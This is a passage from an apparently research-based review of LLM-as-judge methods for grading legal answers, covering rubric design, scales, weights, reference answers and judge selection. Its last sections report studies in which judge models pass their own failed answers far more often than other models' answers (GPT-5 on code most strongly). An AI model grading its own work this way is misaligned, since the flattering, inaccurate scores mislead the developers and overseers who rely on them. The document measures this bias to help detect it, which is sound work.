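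Enguehard and colleagues tested the method on about 1,000 questions and answers about contracts from Robin AI, the legal AI company where most of them worked, and on 170 from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks. They compared its scores with lawyers' ratings on a five-point scale. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. They also used it to run several ready-made judges from the DeepEval toolkit, so this comparison too keeps the model the same. The DeepEval judges were given the contract but no reference answer. The last row for each quality gives the best result from measures such as ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore, which did use a reference answer.

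| Quality | Method | Robin AI contracts | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | LeMAJ | .26 | .70 |
| | DeepEval, correctness | .08 | .02 |
| | DeepEval, hallucination | .08 | .00 |
| | Best similarity measure | .16 | .20 |
| Relevance | LeMAJ | .37 | .35 |
| | DeepEval, answer relevancy | .00 | .08 |
| | DeepEval, faithfulness | .05 | −.13 |
| | Best similarity measure | .17 | .25 |

LeMAJ had the highest correlation in every comparison, but the baselines were weak. None of them was a judge with a reference answer or a rubric, and the DeepEval prompt for correctness is simply a request for a "legal expert" to evaluate the correctness of the answer. Three of LeMAJ's four correlations are also low.

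The .70 correlation may overstate how well the judge spots a model's own errors. Models had produced very few wrong answers to the LegalBench questions, so Enguehard and colleagues wrote 20 wrong or partly wrong ones by hand and added them to the other 150. A judge that spots these will get a high correlation, and errors that a lawyer plants may be easier to spot than a model's own. On the Robin AI contracts, where more than 90% of the answers were typically fully correct, the correlation was only .26, though Enguehard and colleagues point out that correlation is unstable in such a sample. They also report that LeMAJ's correctness score, after rounding, matched the lawyers' 95% of the time, but a judge that called every answer correct would have matched more than 90% of the time.

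Splitting the answer seemed to help people agree on correctness. Two lawyers' agreement was .77 when they rated each of the 150 LegalBench answers as a whole, and .88 when they labelled LeMAJ's data points. Their agreement on relevance barely changed, from .53 to .54. Splitting an answer makes it easier to see whether each statement is true, but lawyers still have to decide how much a client needs to know. LeMAJ's labels were often wrong on this point too. In a review of 212 labelling errors, the most common kind was being too lenient about the level of detail, which accounted for 90 cases.

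The method also needs a document that settles what is true, which a contract usually does for questions about its own terms. An exam script deals with law that no single document contains, so the judge would have to decide from memory which points were missing. Nagl adds that a rubric fixes in advance what counts and who is responsible for that choice, whereas splitting an answer only organizes the checking. Under LeMAJ, two answers to the same question could lose credit for different omissions, because the judge draws up a new list for each answer.

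### How much the standard explains

Nagl's survey calls a rubric written for the task the most effective way to raise agreement between a judge and human graders. The comparisons above mostly support this, as do the studies outside law that Nagl cites. For the German exams, though, the choice of model mattered about as much. With both aids on the public-law scripts, the 27 models' kappas ranged from −.03 to .91. Switching from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5 raised the kappa by .55, while adding both aids to GPT-5's prompt raised it by .33. But the model doesn't always matter more, since a few open models gained more than .8 from the aids. The effects of the model and the aids also depend on each other, because a rubric helps little if the model can't apply it.

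The studies by Al Zubaer and colleagues and by Cope and colleagues used 292 scripts in total, from only six exams. All 71 criminal-law scripts answer one case, and all 16 public-law scripts answer another. Each exam has its own rubric, so the studies tested only six sets of grading instructions. If the public-law rubric happened to be unusually clear, all 16 scripts would benefit. The public-law set is also small enough for chance to affect the results. When Al Zubaer and colleagues assigned random grades to those scripts, the kappas had a standard deviation of .37.

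Both German sets come from earlier studies, so GradeLegal is not independent evidence alongside them, but it does allow a useful comparison. Strecker and colleagues had used Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 16 public-law scripts with the sample solution and the rubric. Al Zubaer and colleagues calculate a kappa of .76 for that setup and .88 for their own, which used the same model, scripts and aids. The rest of the prompt and the way the model is run can apparently change kappa by .12, which is more than the gap between many of the models.

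It also matters whose grades the judge is meant to match. The instructor who graded the public-law scripts also wrote the sample solution and the rubric that GPT-5 received. The rubrics for the American exams came from law professors too, as Daniel Schwarcz, another co-author, points out in Artificial Lawyer's *AI Can Grade Law School Exams About As Well As Professors* (2025). A rubric reflects its writer's preferences as well as the law, so a judge that follows it will agree more with that person. Posner likewise says that the more structured the rubric, the more closely the machine approximates a particular professor's approach. This is useful to a professor who wants help with their own exam, but if a benchmark is supposed to measure legal skill in general, some of the increase from .58 to .91 may just be a better imitation of one instructor.

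The criminal-law result partly addresses this worry. Research assistants had graded those scripts with the sample solution, and a different legal expert wrote the rubric afterwards from the instructor's guidance. GPT-5 still improved more with the rubric than with the solution. Its kappa of .60 was much lower than in public law, but the scripts were also four times as long and the case was more open, so it's hard to say how much of the gap comes from the rubric.

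A single reference answer can also lead the judge to mark down a defensible answer that reaches a different result. Suppose the sample solution to the pigeon case finds the feeding ban void because the city council passed it without putting it on the agenda. A student argues, with good reasons, that this mistake doesn't affect the ban's validity, and goes on to examine whether the ban is proportionate. A judge that compares the script with the solution will treat the result as wrong and find nothing that matches the proportionality analysis, even though German courts protect defensible views like this one. If only one of the 16 students argues this way, the judge can grade that student badly and still have an excellent kappa.

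There is some evidence that judges given a reference answer treat sound alternatives as mistakes. The prompt for BenGER's judge instructs it to credit defensible alternatives, but by Nagl's account, two of the areas where it disagreed most with the reviewers were presentation and results reached by a different route from the reference. Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBAM*, used some extreme examples to check the reference-based judges in another benchmark of German public-law cases. The reference solutions scored 100, while solutions to the wrong case and mere repetitions of the facts scored 0. Those checks would expose a judge that rewards any long legal text, but not one that penalizes sound alternatives, because none of the examples was a good answer that differed from the reference.

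A task-specific rubric can avoid the problem if its author anticipates it. In the pigeon case, it could give points for recognizing that the item was missing from the agenda and for arguing about the consequences, whichever conclusion the student reaches. If the rubric instead gave those points for concluding that the ban is void, the same student would lose marks as under the sample solution, and the list of reasons would make the deduction look more convincing.

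## Writing the rubric: what earns points, on what scale and with what weight

For every item in a task-specific rubric, the writer has to choose, as in the pigeon case, between rewarding a conclusion and rewarding the argument for it.

### Results, issues and arguments

A rubric item can award points for stating a result, spotting an issue or making an argument. For the client who lent a friend 50,000 yuan without mentioning interest, the item "States that the friend owes no interest for the past year" rewards a result. "Asks whether the friend owes interest" rewards spotting an issue. "Explains that the friend owes no interest because the two never agreed on any" rewards an argument.

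Results are the easiest to check, but an answer can get a yes-or-no result right by luck. Nagl recommends giving credit instead for stating the legal requirement, applying it to the facts and weighing the arguments. Points for identifying issues don't depend on the conclusion, but a model that lists every issue it can think of will earn most of those points.

A right result can also rest on bad reasoning. An answer might tell the client that the friend owes nothing because private loans never bear interest. The conclusion is correct, but a client who believes the reason may give up interest that another borrower has agreed to pay. A framework from Bologna therefore scores the truth of an answer and the soundness of its reasoning separately. The survey *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) also separates results from reasoning and adds a third dimension for problems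 such as unfair bias.

*PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a high score can hide weaknesses in an answer. The question concerned a divorced couple who went on living together and later disagreed about lottery winnings. A judge with no rubric gave one model's answer 76.5 points out of 80. With a rubric, the same answer got 49: all 10 points for its conclusion, but 10 of 20 for the facts, 24 of 30 for the reasoning and 5 of 20 for the statutes. Shi and colleagues chose this example to make their point, so it doesn't show how often the two methods differ this much.

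Their case-analysis rubrics give ten points for each step of reasoning and five for each key fact or statute. Sometimes the steps earn points only if they are in the right order. An answer about copying an image, for instance, must first establish that copyright protects the image, because otherwise there is nothing to infringe. A fixed order makes sense for a formal legal opinion, but it seems harsh for advice to a client, who loses nothing if two sound paragraphs come in the wrong order.

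### Yes-or-no items or levels

The rubric's author also has to decide whether the judge can give partial credit for an item. Two studies of long research reports, neither specifically about law, favour yes-or-no verdicts. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 2,593 items written for 101 research tasks and compared three judges' verdicts with those of nine human annotators. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with three judges on 3,695 verdicts. Both measured agreement by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each type of verdict, which gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones.

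| Study | Satisfied or not | Satisfied, partly satisfied or not |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | .72 to .76 | .53 to .57 |
| DRBench Pro | .84 to .89 | .63 to .81 |

These figures make yes-or-no items look better than they are. In both studies, the judges gave three-level verdicts, and the researchers then counted "partly satisfied" as "not satisfied". Merging two labels removes every disagreement between them and can't create a new one. Random verdicts would also score higher with two labels than with three (about .50 against .33 if all the labels are equally common). The studies show that much of the disagreement was about partial credit, but not that a judge does better when its prompt asks for a yes or a no.

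Nagl objects that coarse labels raise agreement partly by throwing information away. If the item is "explains when the client can get the money back", an answer that mentions the right to demand repayment but omits the reasonable period deserves something between yes and no. The rubric's author can keep that distinction by splitting the item into two yes-or-no items, one for the right to demand repayment and one for the reasonable period.

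*Unpacking Legal Reasoning in LLMs* (Yu, Huang and Shao, 2025) splits six Taiwanese essay questions on family and inheritance law into 68 sub-questions, covering the issues, the statutes and the calculation of shares. But Nagl cites studies in which ever smaller items did not help, and suggests one step for each piece of legal work, with a few yes-or-no requirements in each. Splitting probably can't capture everything either. For example, a grader can tick off every argument in a proportionality analysis without noticing that the student never weighed them against each other.

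Yes-or-no items don't guarantee agreement among experts either. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks that includes law, two experts marked each item as present or absent and agreed with a kappa of only .59. Two of the three judges agreed with the experts about as well, at .60. Scales with several levels can also work, as in *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, where the judge used scales from 1 to 5 and reached weighted kappas of .63 to .86 with human graders. These figures are higher, but they don't show that levels are better, because weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses and the tasks were different.

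Even a yes-or-no item needs a rule for answers that partly meet it. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that judges were stricter than human experts about whether an answer met an item, probably because they treated partial fulfilment differently. "Cites Articles 675 and 680" leaves the judge to decide how much credit to give for citing only one, whereas splitting it into two items gives each article its own credit. Adding short examples to items also helps a little, raising agreement by one to four points out of a hundred when Sharma and colleagues tried it.

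Nagl would also keep "not met" separate from verdicts that the item doesn't apply, that the judge is uncertain, or that a technical check failed. Only "not met" is a reason to withhold points from the answer.

### How wide the scale should be

For qualities that do need levels, such as the clarity of the writing, the rubric's author has to choose a scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six models used each scale to score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six collections, none of them legal. The researchers compared the students' average with the models' average, using the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement.

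| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | .853 | .805 | .840 |
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | .905 | .878 | .928 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | .582 | .463 | .567 |
| Open questions (MT-Bench) | .517 | .570 | .470 |

The 0-to-5 scale did best overall, but it beat the 0-to-100 scale by only .013. Agreement was much lower on the summaries and open questions, which are more like legal answers, than on the pairs of sentences. On the open questions, the 0-to-10 scale did best. But there were only 25 items of each kind, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

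Li and colleagues allowed fractional scores, so a judge could give a 3.7 even on the shortest scale. The experiment therefore compares ranges of numbers and doesn't test whether a judge should have fewer levels. They also used models that are now one to three years old. When they re-ran two of the models at four temperatures, the 0-to-5 scale came first or tied for first in six of the eight comparisons.

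Li and colleagues show more clearly that scores from different scales are not interchangeable. They converted each judge's scores on the three scales to the same range and compared them. The intraclass correlation averaged .96 on moral choices but only .74 on the open questions. A judge that gives an answer 4 out of 5 may not give it 80 out of 100, so a benchmark that switches from the first scale to the second can't simply multiply the old scores by 20.

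Going slightly above five levels doesn't seem to help either. In a test on health questions, *Judging the Judges* (2026) got .263 with a five-point scale and .254 with a seven-point one. Its method recovers some of the detail that a short scale loses by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. A judge that gives 4 the highest probability but also gives 5 some might end up at 4.3. The developer needs access to those probabilities, which not every provider offers.

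A 0 to 5 scale is a reasonable default for the few items in a legal rubric that need levels, but the evidence for it is limited.

### Weights and the total

Once the judge has a verdict for each item, the weights determine the total. Sharma and colleagues give each item a weight w from −5 to 5, with negative weights for mistakes, and a mark m of 1, .5 or 0 for how far the answer meets it. The score is:

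Score = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) / (sum of the positive weights)

They call items with weights of 4 or 5 mandatory and those up to 3 optional, but the formula doesn't require an answer to meet the mandatory ones. If a rubric has one mandatory item worth 5 and ten optional items worth 2 each, an answer that misses only the mandatory item still scores 20/25, or 80%. If an item is essential, the rubric's author needs a separate rule that caps the total when an answer misses it.

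Nagl describes three ways in which German law graders distribute points. In the first, every point belongs to a step of the expected solution. In the second, most points belong to steps, but a fixed share rewards named qualities such as structure and style. One proposal sets this share at 15% to 25%. In the third, the grader awards points from a pool for overall impression. Nagl rejects the third for a judge model because nobody can check why it awarded those points. But a rubric with no room for overall quality may not give a very good answer enough credit, so Nagl would accept a small component, perhaps a tenth of the points, if the judge gives a written reason each time.

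Point schemes also help human graders agree. Nagl reports that Strecker and colleagues had two groups of graders mark the same public-law mock exam. The spread of the grades was 5.25 points in the group without a scheme and 2.94 in the group with one.

A program should add up the points, because language models make mistakes when adding. Under the 4-2-2 rubric, the judge had only three small numbers to add for each answer, but PLawBench's rubrics average 14 to 23 items, depending on the task. If the rubric's author later changes an item from two points to three, a program can also recalculate every total without the judge rereading the answers.

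The program can also convert points to grades, using a table from the examiner. Germany's Constitutional Court has held that examiners may not set the performance needed to pass without considering average results. The examiner may therefore have to set the table after seeing the class's results, but must then apply it to every script.

### Invented authority and fatal errors

Under the 4-2-2 rubric, an answer can earn points for citing an invented article. To prevent this, the rubric's author can name the articles that earn credit and add a separate item that deducts points for invented ones. A program can check that item, while the judge decides whether the cited law supports the advice.

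The deduction matters when a model is unsure of a citation. If a correct citation earns one point and an invented one loses none, a guess can only raise the score. If an invented citation loses two points, a guess that is right with probability p gains p − 2(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above two thirds. Training or choosing a model on such a rubric therefore favors leaving out citations it is less sure of. Shi and colleagues are stricter in their drafting tasks, deducting ten points for every wrong citation, whether the error is in the provision's number, content or validity.

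Before using a rubric, the developer can add an invented authority to a real answer and check that the score doesn't go up. Nagl recommends this test and several others, such as padding the answer or removing a decisive reason.

Some errors are so serious that the answer should fail whatever else it contains. Examiners disagree about which errors these are, so Nagl advises listing them in advance. Without such a list, a grading model may add up the points for everything the answer did well. In a Polish study, one gave high marks to draft judgments that the examiners had failed. Shi and colleagues' consultation rubrics take away all the points if the model being graded encourages the client to backdate a contract or forge chat records.

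Under a rule like this, one false alarm by the judge can turn a good answer into a zero. It seems wise to have a lawyer look at every answer that the judge fails for a fatal error, and there shouldn't be many.

### Alternative solutions and follow-on errors

In a legal opinion, the answer to one question often decides whether the next one comes up. In Nagl's example, question A is worth four points and step B is worth six, but B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A student who answers no to A, with good reasons, has nothing to say about B.

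The table compares that student with two others who answer yes. The last column leaves B out of the total when it doesn't arise.

| Student | Points | Out of 10 | Leaving out B if it doesn't arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers yes, does A and B well | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Answers yes, does A well and half of B | 7 | 70% | 70% |
| Defensibly answers no, does A well | 4 | 40% | 100% |

Neither total is fair. If the maximum is ten points, the third student gets less than half marks despite making no mistakes. With B left out, the same student gets full marks for less than half the work and scores higher than someone who handled a harder problem reasonably well. Marking B as "not applicable" therefore isn't enough. The examiner needs a rule that gives the third student a comparable chance to earn points, such as credit for the questions that arise after a no. B still counts in some German exams,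 which ask for an auxiliary opinion where the student analyses B as if the answer to A were yes.

Suppose a student wrongly answers no when asked whether two people made a contract, then correctly explains what follows from that answer. The later steps differ from the sample solution only because of the first mistake. German courts call this a follow-on error and don't allow examiners to penalize it again. The judge should compare the later steps with the student's own earlier decision, while the examiner decides how many points to deduct for the original mistake. A new mistake in a later step still counts against the student.

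These rules are hard for a judge to apply because it must keep track of the answer's earlier conclusions. If an answer contradicts itself, the judge also must not pick whichever version earns more points. Nagl found no study that tested an automatic grader of legal answers on alternative solutions or follow-on errors.

Nagl reports that in a study of Thai bar essays, the grading regulation left a point open and three examiners split over it. Of 26 judges, 22 scored in or near the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, although it was defensible. The examiners disagreed about the same answers, so this isn't quite the case of a student who takes another route. Still, a rubric author who wants to give credit for a minority view should write it into the rubric rather than rely on the judge to supply it.

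### Who writes the rubric, and at what cost

Thirty-nine legal experts wrote PLawBench's 850 questions, reference answers and rubrics. Each question took three hours, or about 2,550 hours in total. Shi and colleagues put the labour cost at more than 100 yuan per question, or more than 85,000 yuan in total. A second expert reviewed each case, and law professors checked a random fifth of the finished set. Sharma and colleagues needed over 2,800 hours for 101 tasks, or about 28 hours per task.

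A model can write rubrics much faster. Huang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to write 44,102 items for 144 research tasks, far more than a group of lawyers could reasonably produce. But Nagl reports that model-written rubrics have fallen short of expert ones in the comparisons so far. Those comparisons may slightly understate what models can do, because the models had no reference solution to work from. In a Korean bar-exam benchmark, a model derived its rubrics from expert solutions, though attorneys reviewed only 27% of them. The judge's scores correlated with attorneys' scores at about .8, or .7 on the hard items.

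Having a model polish a rubric that people wrote can also make it worse. When Sharma and colleagues had a model rewrite their items with extra qualifications and examples, agreement between model judges and people fell by 15 to 22 points out of 100. They suspect the rewriting changed the items' meaning and emphasis. The examples themselves were probably not the problem, because short examples written by people had improved agreement.

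The model that writes the rubrics may also affect which model ranks first. Claude Opus 5 led Huang and colleagues' ranking, which used rubrics written by another Claude model. When they rebuilt ten cases with Kimi K2.6, a model from a different company, Claude's lead over Grok 4.5 fell from 5.6 points to 2.6. The rubrics may not be the reason, because Kimi also wrote new tasks and ten cases is a very small sample. It would still be better for people, or several models, to write the rubrics for a benchmark that compares models.

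A model can save time by drafting an exam rubric, but the examiner has to approve it, because the sample solution doesn't show what students can manage in five hours or which alternatives are equally good. Nagl suggests that the draft should mark which items come from the solution and which are the model's own assumptions, so that the examiner knows what to check. If the examiner finds a mistake in the rubric after grading has begun, every script needs regrading on the items that changed.

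### A rubric for one loan question

The loan question needs only one new fact to raise most of these problems:

"A year ago I lent a friend 50,000 yuan. He said he would pay me back after selling his old flat, but he still hasn't sold it. We never mentioned interest. Can I ask for the money back now, and can I charge interest for the year?"

The answer on interest is still no under Article 680 of the Civil Code, but the answer on repayment is now open to argument. If the promise set a repayment date, the client has to wait for the sale. If it was too vague to set one, the client can demand the money within a reasonable period under Article 675.

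The following rubric replaces the general criteria of helpfulness, relevance and completeness with ten items. The last column scores this answer:

"You can ask for the money now. Your friend may never sell the flat, so his promise didn't set a repayment date. Article 675 of the Civil Code lets you demand repayment within a reasonable period. You can also charge 6% for the year, because Article 1302 gives every lender interest at the market rate. You can write to him and ask him to pay 53,000 yuan within 30 days."

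| Item | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recognizes that repayment depends on whether the promise set a date | 2 | 2 |
| 2. Gives a reason for its view of the promise (e.g. the friend may never sell) | 2 | 2 |
| 3. Gives the advice that follows from that view: demand the money and allow a reasonable period, or wait for the sale | 2 | 2 |
| 4. States that the friend owes no interest for the past year | 2 | 0 |
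| 5. Explains that the two never agreed on interest | 1 | 0 |
| 6. Cites Article 675 on repayment | 1 | 1 |
| 7. Cites Article 680 on interest | 1 | 0 |
| 8. Suggests a next step that fits its own advice (e.g. a written demand with a deadline) | 1 | 1 |
| 9. Cites an article that doesn't exist or misstates one | −2 each | −2 |
| 10. Advises the client to fake evidence (e.g. backdate a loan agreement) | total becomes 0 | no |
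| Total | 12 | 6 |

A literal reading of the 4-2-2 rubric would give this answer all eight points, but the rubric here gives it half marks. The answer loses all four points for items 4, 5 and 7 because its advice on interest is wrong, and another two for the invented article. Item 4 gives points for the result alone, which is acceptable because the Civil Code allows only one result.

The demand for 53,000 yuan is also wrong, but only because the answer has already added 3,000 yuan in interest. This is a follow-on error, so the answer keeps its point for item 8.

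The new rubric also changes how citations affect the ranking. Correct advice gets 12 points if it cites both real articles, 10 if it cites nothing and 8 if it cites only an invented article. Under the 4-2-2 rubric, the answer with the invented article scored higher than the one with no citation and the same as the one with the real articles.

An answer that treats the sale as the repayment date and tells the client to wait can still get all 12 points. But item 3 is slightly easier for that answer to meet, because it only has to say "wait", while the other answer has to mention both the demand and the reasonable period. To even this out, the rubric's author could also require the "wait" answer to explain what the client can do if the friend stops trying to sell.

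## Choosing the judge model: ability and self-preference

A developer needs a capable judge, because even a good rubric is little help to a weak one, as Llama-3.3-70B's results on the German exams showed. But the most capable models are often the ones a benchmark is comparing, and a judge can score its own answers too highly.

### Knowing the answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested in *No Free Labels* how far a judge model's grading depends on its ability to answer the question itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with reference solutions, and the team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human annotators marked each answer right or wrong. Five of the six models then graded the answers too. Because each judge had also answered the questions, the team could compare its grading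 on those it had answered correctly with its grading on the rest.

The table gives the kappas with the human verdicts for three of the judges, using single-answer scoring.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | .46 | .52 | .59 |
| | Wrong | .16 | .13 | .81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | .61 | .54 | .73 |
| | Wrong | .13 | .23 | .69 |
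| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | .31 | .37 | .54 |
| | Wrong | .08 | .21 | .56 |

Without a reference answer, the judges were close to useless on questions they couldn't answer themselves. A reference answer from an expert fixed most of the problem, and a small model with one could grade better than GPT-4o without one. These are all 2024 models, and a current model would get far more of the questions right. But a benchmark that is hard for current models is presumably also hard for them to grade.

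The reference has to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' kappa was .46 with no reference and .69 with an expert's. When the team inserted an error into the expert reference, kappa fell to .21. Such errors aren't rare in model-written references. Of the 40 GPT-4 solutions that came with the MT-Bench questions, 15 had a wrong result or faulty reasoning. With GPT-4o solutions that people had checked, kappa was .61, nearly as high as with the experts' own. This supports the method Hu and colleagues used for their civil-law references, in which a model wrote the draft and lawyers corrected it.

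A weak judge model may grade legal answers poorly even when it is given the right answer. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEGIT, a benchmark built from 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments. A model broke each judgment into a tree of issues, with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion on each. In a life insurance dispute, for example, one issue is whether the death was an accident, and a smaller issue under it is whether the cause was external. An answer earns points for raising an issue and more points for reaching the court's conclusion on it.

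Two independent groups of Korean lawyers checked models' answers to 44 of these cases, and so did ten judge models. Lee and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

| Graders compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| One group of lawyers with the other | .87 |
| GPT and Gemini judges with lawyers | .62 to .74 |
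| Gemma 3 12B with lawyers | .53 |
| Gemma 3 4B with lawyers | .20 |

Gemma 3 4B failed even though its rubric, like every judge's, contained the court's conclusions. The results may differ from those on the finance questions because numbers are easy to compare, whereas a LEGIT judge has to recognize whether an answer raises the same legal issue in other words. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the judge whose errors Lee and colleagues examined most closely, was more lenient than the lawyers because it often accepted a similar but different legal concept as a match.

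A larger model isn't always a better judge, though. Smaller versions of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 tended to grade more strictly than the larger ones, which brought their grades closer to the lawyers'. Lee and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro, but chose Gemini 2.0 Flash for the rest of their work because it agreed well with the lawyers. That seems the right basis for choosing a judge. A model's general reputation can help narrow the choice to a few candidates, but the final decision requires a trial on legal answers that lawyers have graded.

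Using a judge that is more capable than the models it grades may also reduce the amount of human grading needed. A developer can have people grade a sample of the answers and use those grades to correct the judge's errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, cites a proof that if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, such a correction can at most halve the number of human grades needed. A more capable judge is hard to find for a benchmark of the newest models.

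### When a preference is a bias

Krumdick and colleagues also found that judges marked wrong answers as correct more often when they had generated those answers themselves. The gap was largest when the judge had no reference answer or used its own answer as the reference, and it narrowed when the judge had a reference written by an expert.

A judge model that ranks its own answers first may be right, because they may be the best. It shows self-preference bias only if it overrates its own answers more often than it overrates other models' answers. If it overrates both equally often, it is lenient but not biased toward itself.

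Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, turn this into a ratio. They take only the rubric items that an answer really fails and count how often the judge passes them anyway:

Ratio = (share of its own failed items that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failed items that it passes)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means the judge wrongly passes its own failures twice as often as those of unrelated models. Models from the judge's own family don't count as unrelated.

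GPT-5 gives the most extreme example. In a test of programming, its own code failed 337 checks, and as a judge it passed 128 of them, or 38.0%. For the ten unrelated models, it passed an average of 1.88% of failed checks. The ratio is .380/.0188, or about 20. (The average gives each model equal weight. Pooling all the unrelated models' failures, GPT-5 passed 252 of 17,722, or 1.4%, which would make the ratio about 27.)

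### Twelve judges on three kinds of task

Pombal and colleagues had 12 models answer the same questions and grade one another's answers, giving a yes-or-no verdict on each rubric item. The questions came from three collections. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing without commas. LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and each test that the code must pass served as a rubric item. HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by people, many of them on matters of judgment such as tone. A program supplied the correct verdicts for the first two. HealthBench has no such answer key for these models' answers, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges from different companies instead.

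| Judge | Instructions | Code | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | .97 | 1.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | 1.17 | .80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | .71 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 | 2.21 | .96 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | .83 | 1.12 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
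| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1.15 | 1.71 | .90 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | .98 | 1.78 | .93 |

Self-preference persists even when judges grade yes-or-no items with objectively correct verdicts. On code, eight of the 12 ratios are clearly above 1. On instructions, 11 are above 1, but the effect is small, and Pombal and colleagues could establish it statistically for only two judges. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 on instructions is based on only 32 failed items, seven of which it passed.

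Some judges showed no self-preference on some tasks. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 235B had ratios below 1 on code, and half the judges were at or below 1 on the medical rubrics. GPT-oss-120B's ratio of 1.00 probably understates its self-preference, because it was one of the five models whose votes defined the correct verdict. Without its vote, its ratio was about 1.3. The two Llama models stayed well below 1 either way. No judge was at or below 1 on all three tasks, so finding no self-preference on code or medicine is weak evidence that a judge will show none on law.

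A judge with a low ratio can still be inaccurate. Gemma 3 12B shows no bias toward its own answers on code because it passed about 60% of failed answers, whether they were its own or another model's. Its verdicts were right 74% of the time, compared with 97% for GPT-5. GPT-5 is therefore far better for grading answers by unrelated models.

The ratio is a poor guide to how much a ranking changes, so Pombal and colleagues also compared total scores on HealthBench after correcting for each judge's general leniency. GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high out of 100. Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points too high and GPT-5 12.5 points too low, a combined error of 23.4 points. GPT-5 led Gemma 3 4B by 23.5 points under the reference verdicts, so with Gemma 3 4B as the only judge, one of the weakest models in the test would have almost tied with the best.

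Pairwise comparison made the bias considerably worse on the instruction task, while a single overall score was about as biased as a rubric. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge can identify its own answer more easily when another model's answer is next to it. They left GPT-5 and the Claude models out of this test because of the cost, so it covers only open models.

In the medical results, self-preference was slightly stronger on items that take points away, which is another reason to let a program handle a legal rubric's deduction for invented articles.

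### Recognition, shared mistakes and harder errors

The usual explanation for self-preference is that judges recognize their own writing. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that models better at recognizing their own text also favored it more. Pombal and colleagues found something similar when they asked each of nine judges whether it had written each answer. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for judges' own answers that they recognized and 0.72 for those they didn't. On the medical rubrics, the ratios were 1.01 and 0.78.

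That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a judge might be more likely to identify an answer as its own when it rates the answer highly, which would produce the same pattern. Another proposal is that judges favor text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. Pombal and colleagues also tested this, and on code the ratio was still 1.48 among the most predictable answers.

A simpler explanation for self-preference is that a judge shares the mistakes in its own answers, whether or not it recognizes the answers as its own. A model often fails an item because it has misunderstood something, and it will probably misunderstand the same thing when it grades. Suppose a model believes that every private loan in China bears interest at the market rate. It will tell a client who lent a friend 50,000 yuan to charge 6%, and if it grades that advice without a rubric, it will find nothing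 wrong. It would also accept this advice from any other model with the same belief, but its own answers are certain to contain the mistake. Krumdick and colleagues found the same problem with judges that can't answer the question, and a rubric with the right rule should help.

Other researchers question how much of the measured bias is real. Chae and colleagues summarize the objections. One is that many measurements don't separate self-preference from real differences in quality. Another, from a 2026 study by Roytburg and colleagues, is that almost 90% of measured self-preference comes from judges' uncertainty on hard questions.

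Pombal and colleagues' ratio addresses the quality objection by counting only failed items. But a strong model's failures are harder to spot than a weak model's, so any judge might pass more of them. To test this, the team looked at code checks that GPT-5 and one other model had both failed. GPT-5 still passed its own failures 5.5 times as often as Claude 4.5 Sonnet's and 12 times as often as Qwen 3 235B's. Both ratios are below 20 but well above 1. The test can't rule out shared misunderstanding, though, because two programs can fail the same check for different reasons, and GPT-5 may be able to detect only the other model's mistake.

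Chae and colleagues tested self-preference using choices instead of writing. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, 30 times. The models then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. The team then controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings for each criterion on two neighbouring scores. The remaining self-preference was .003 points.

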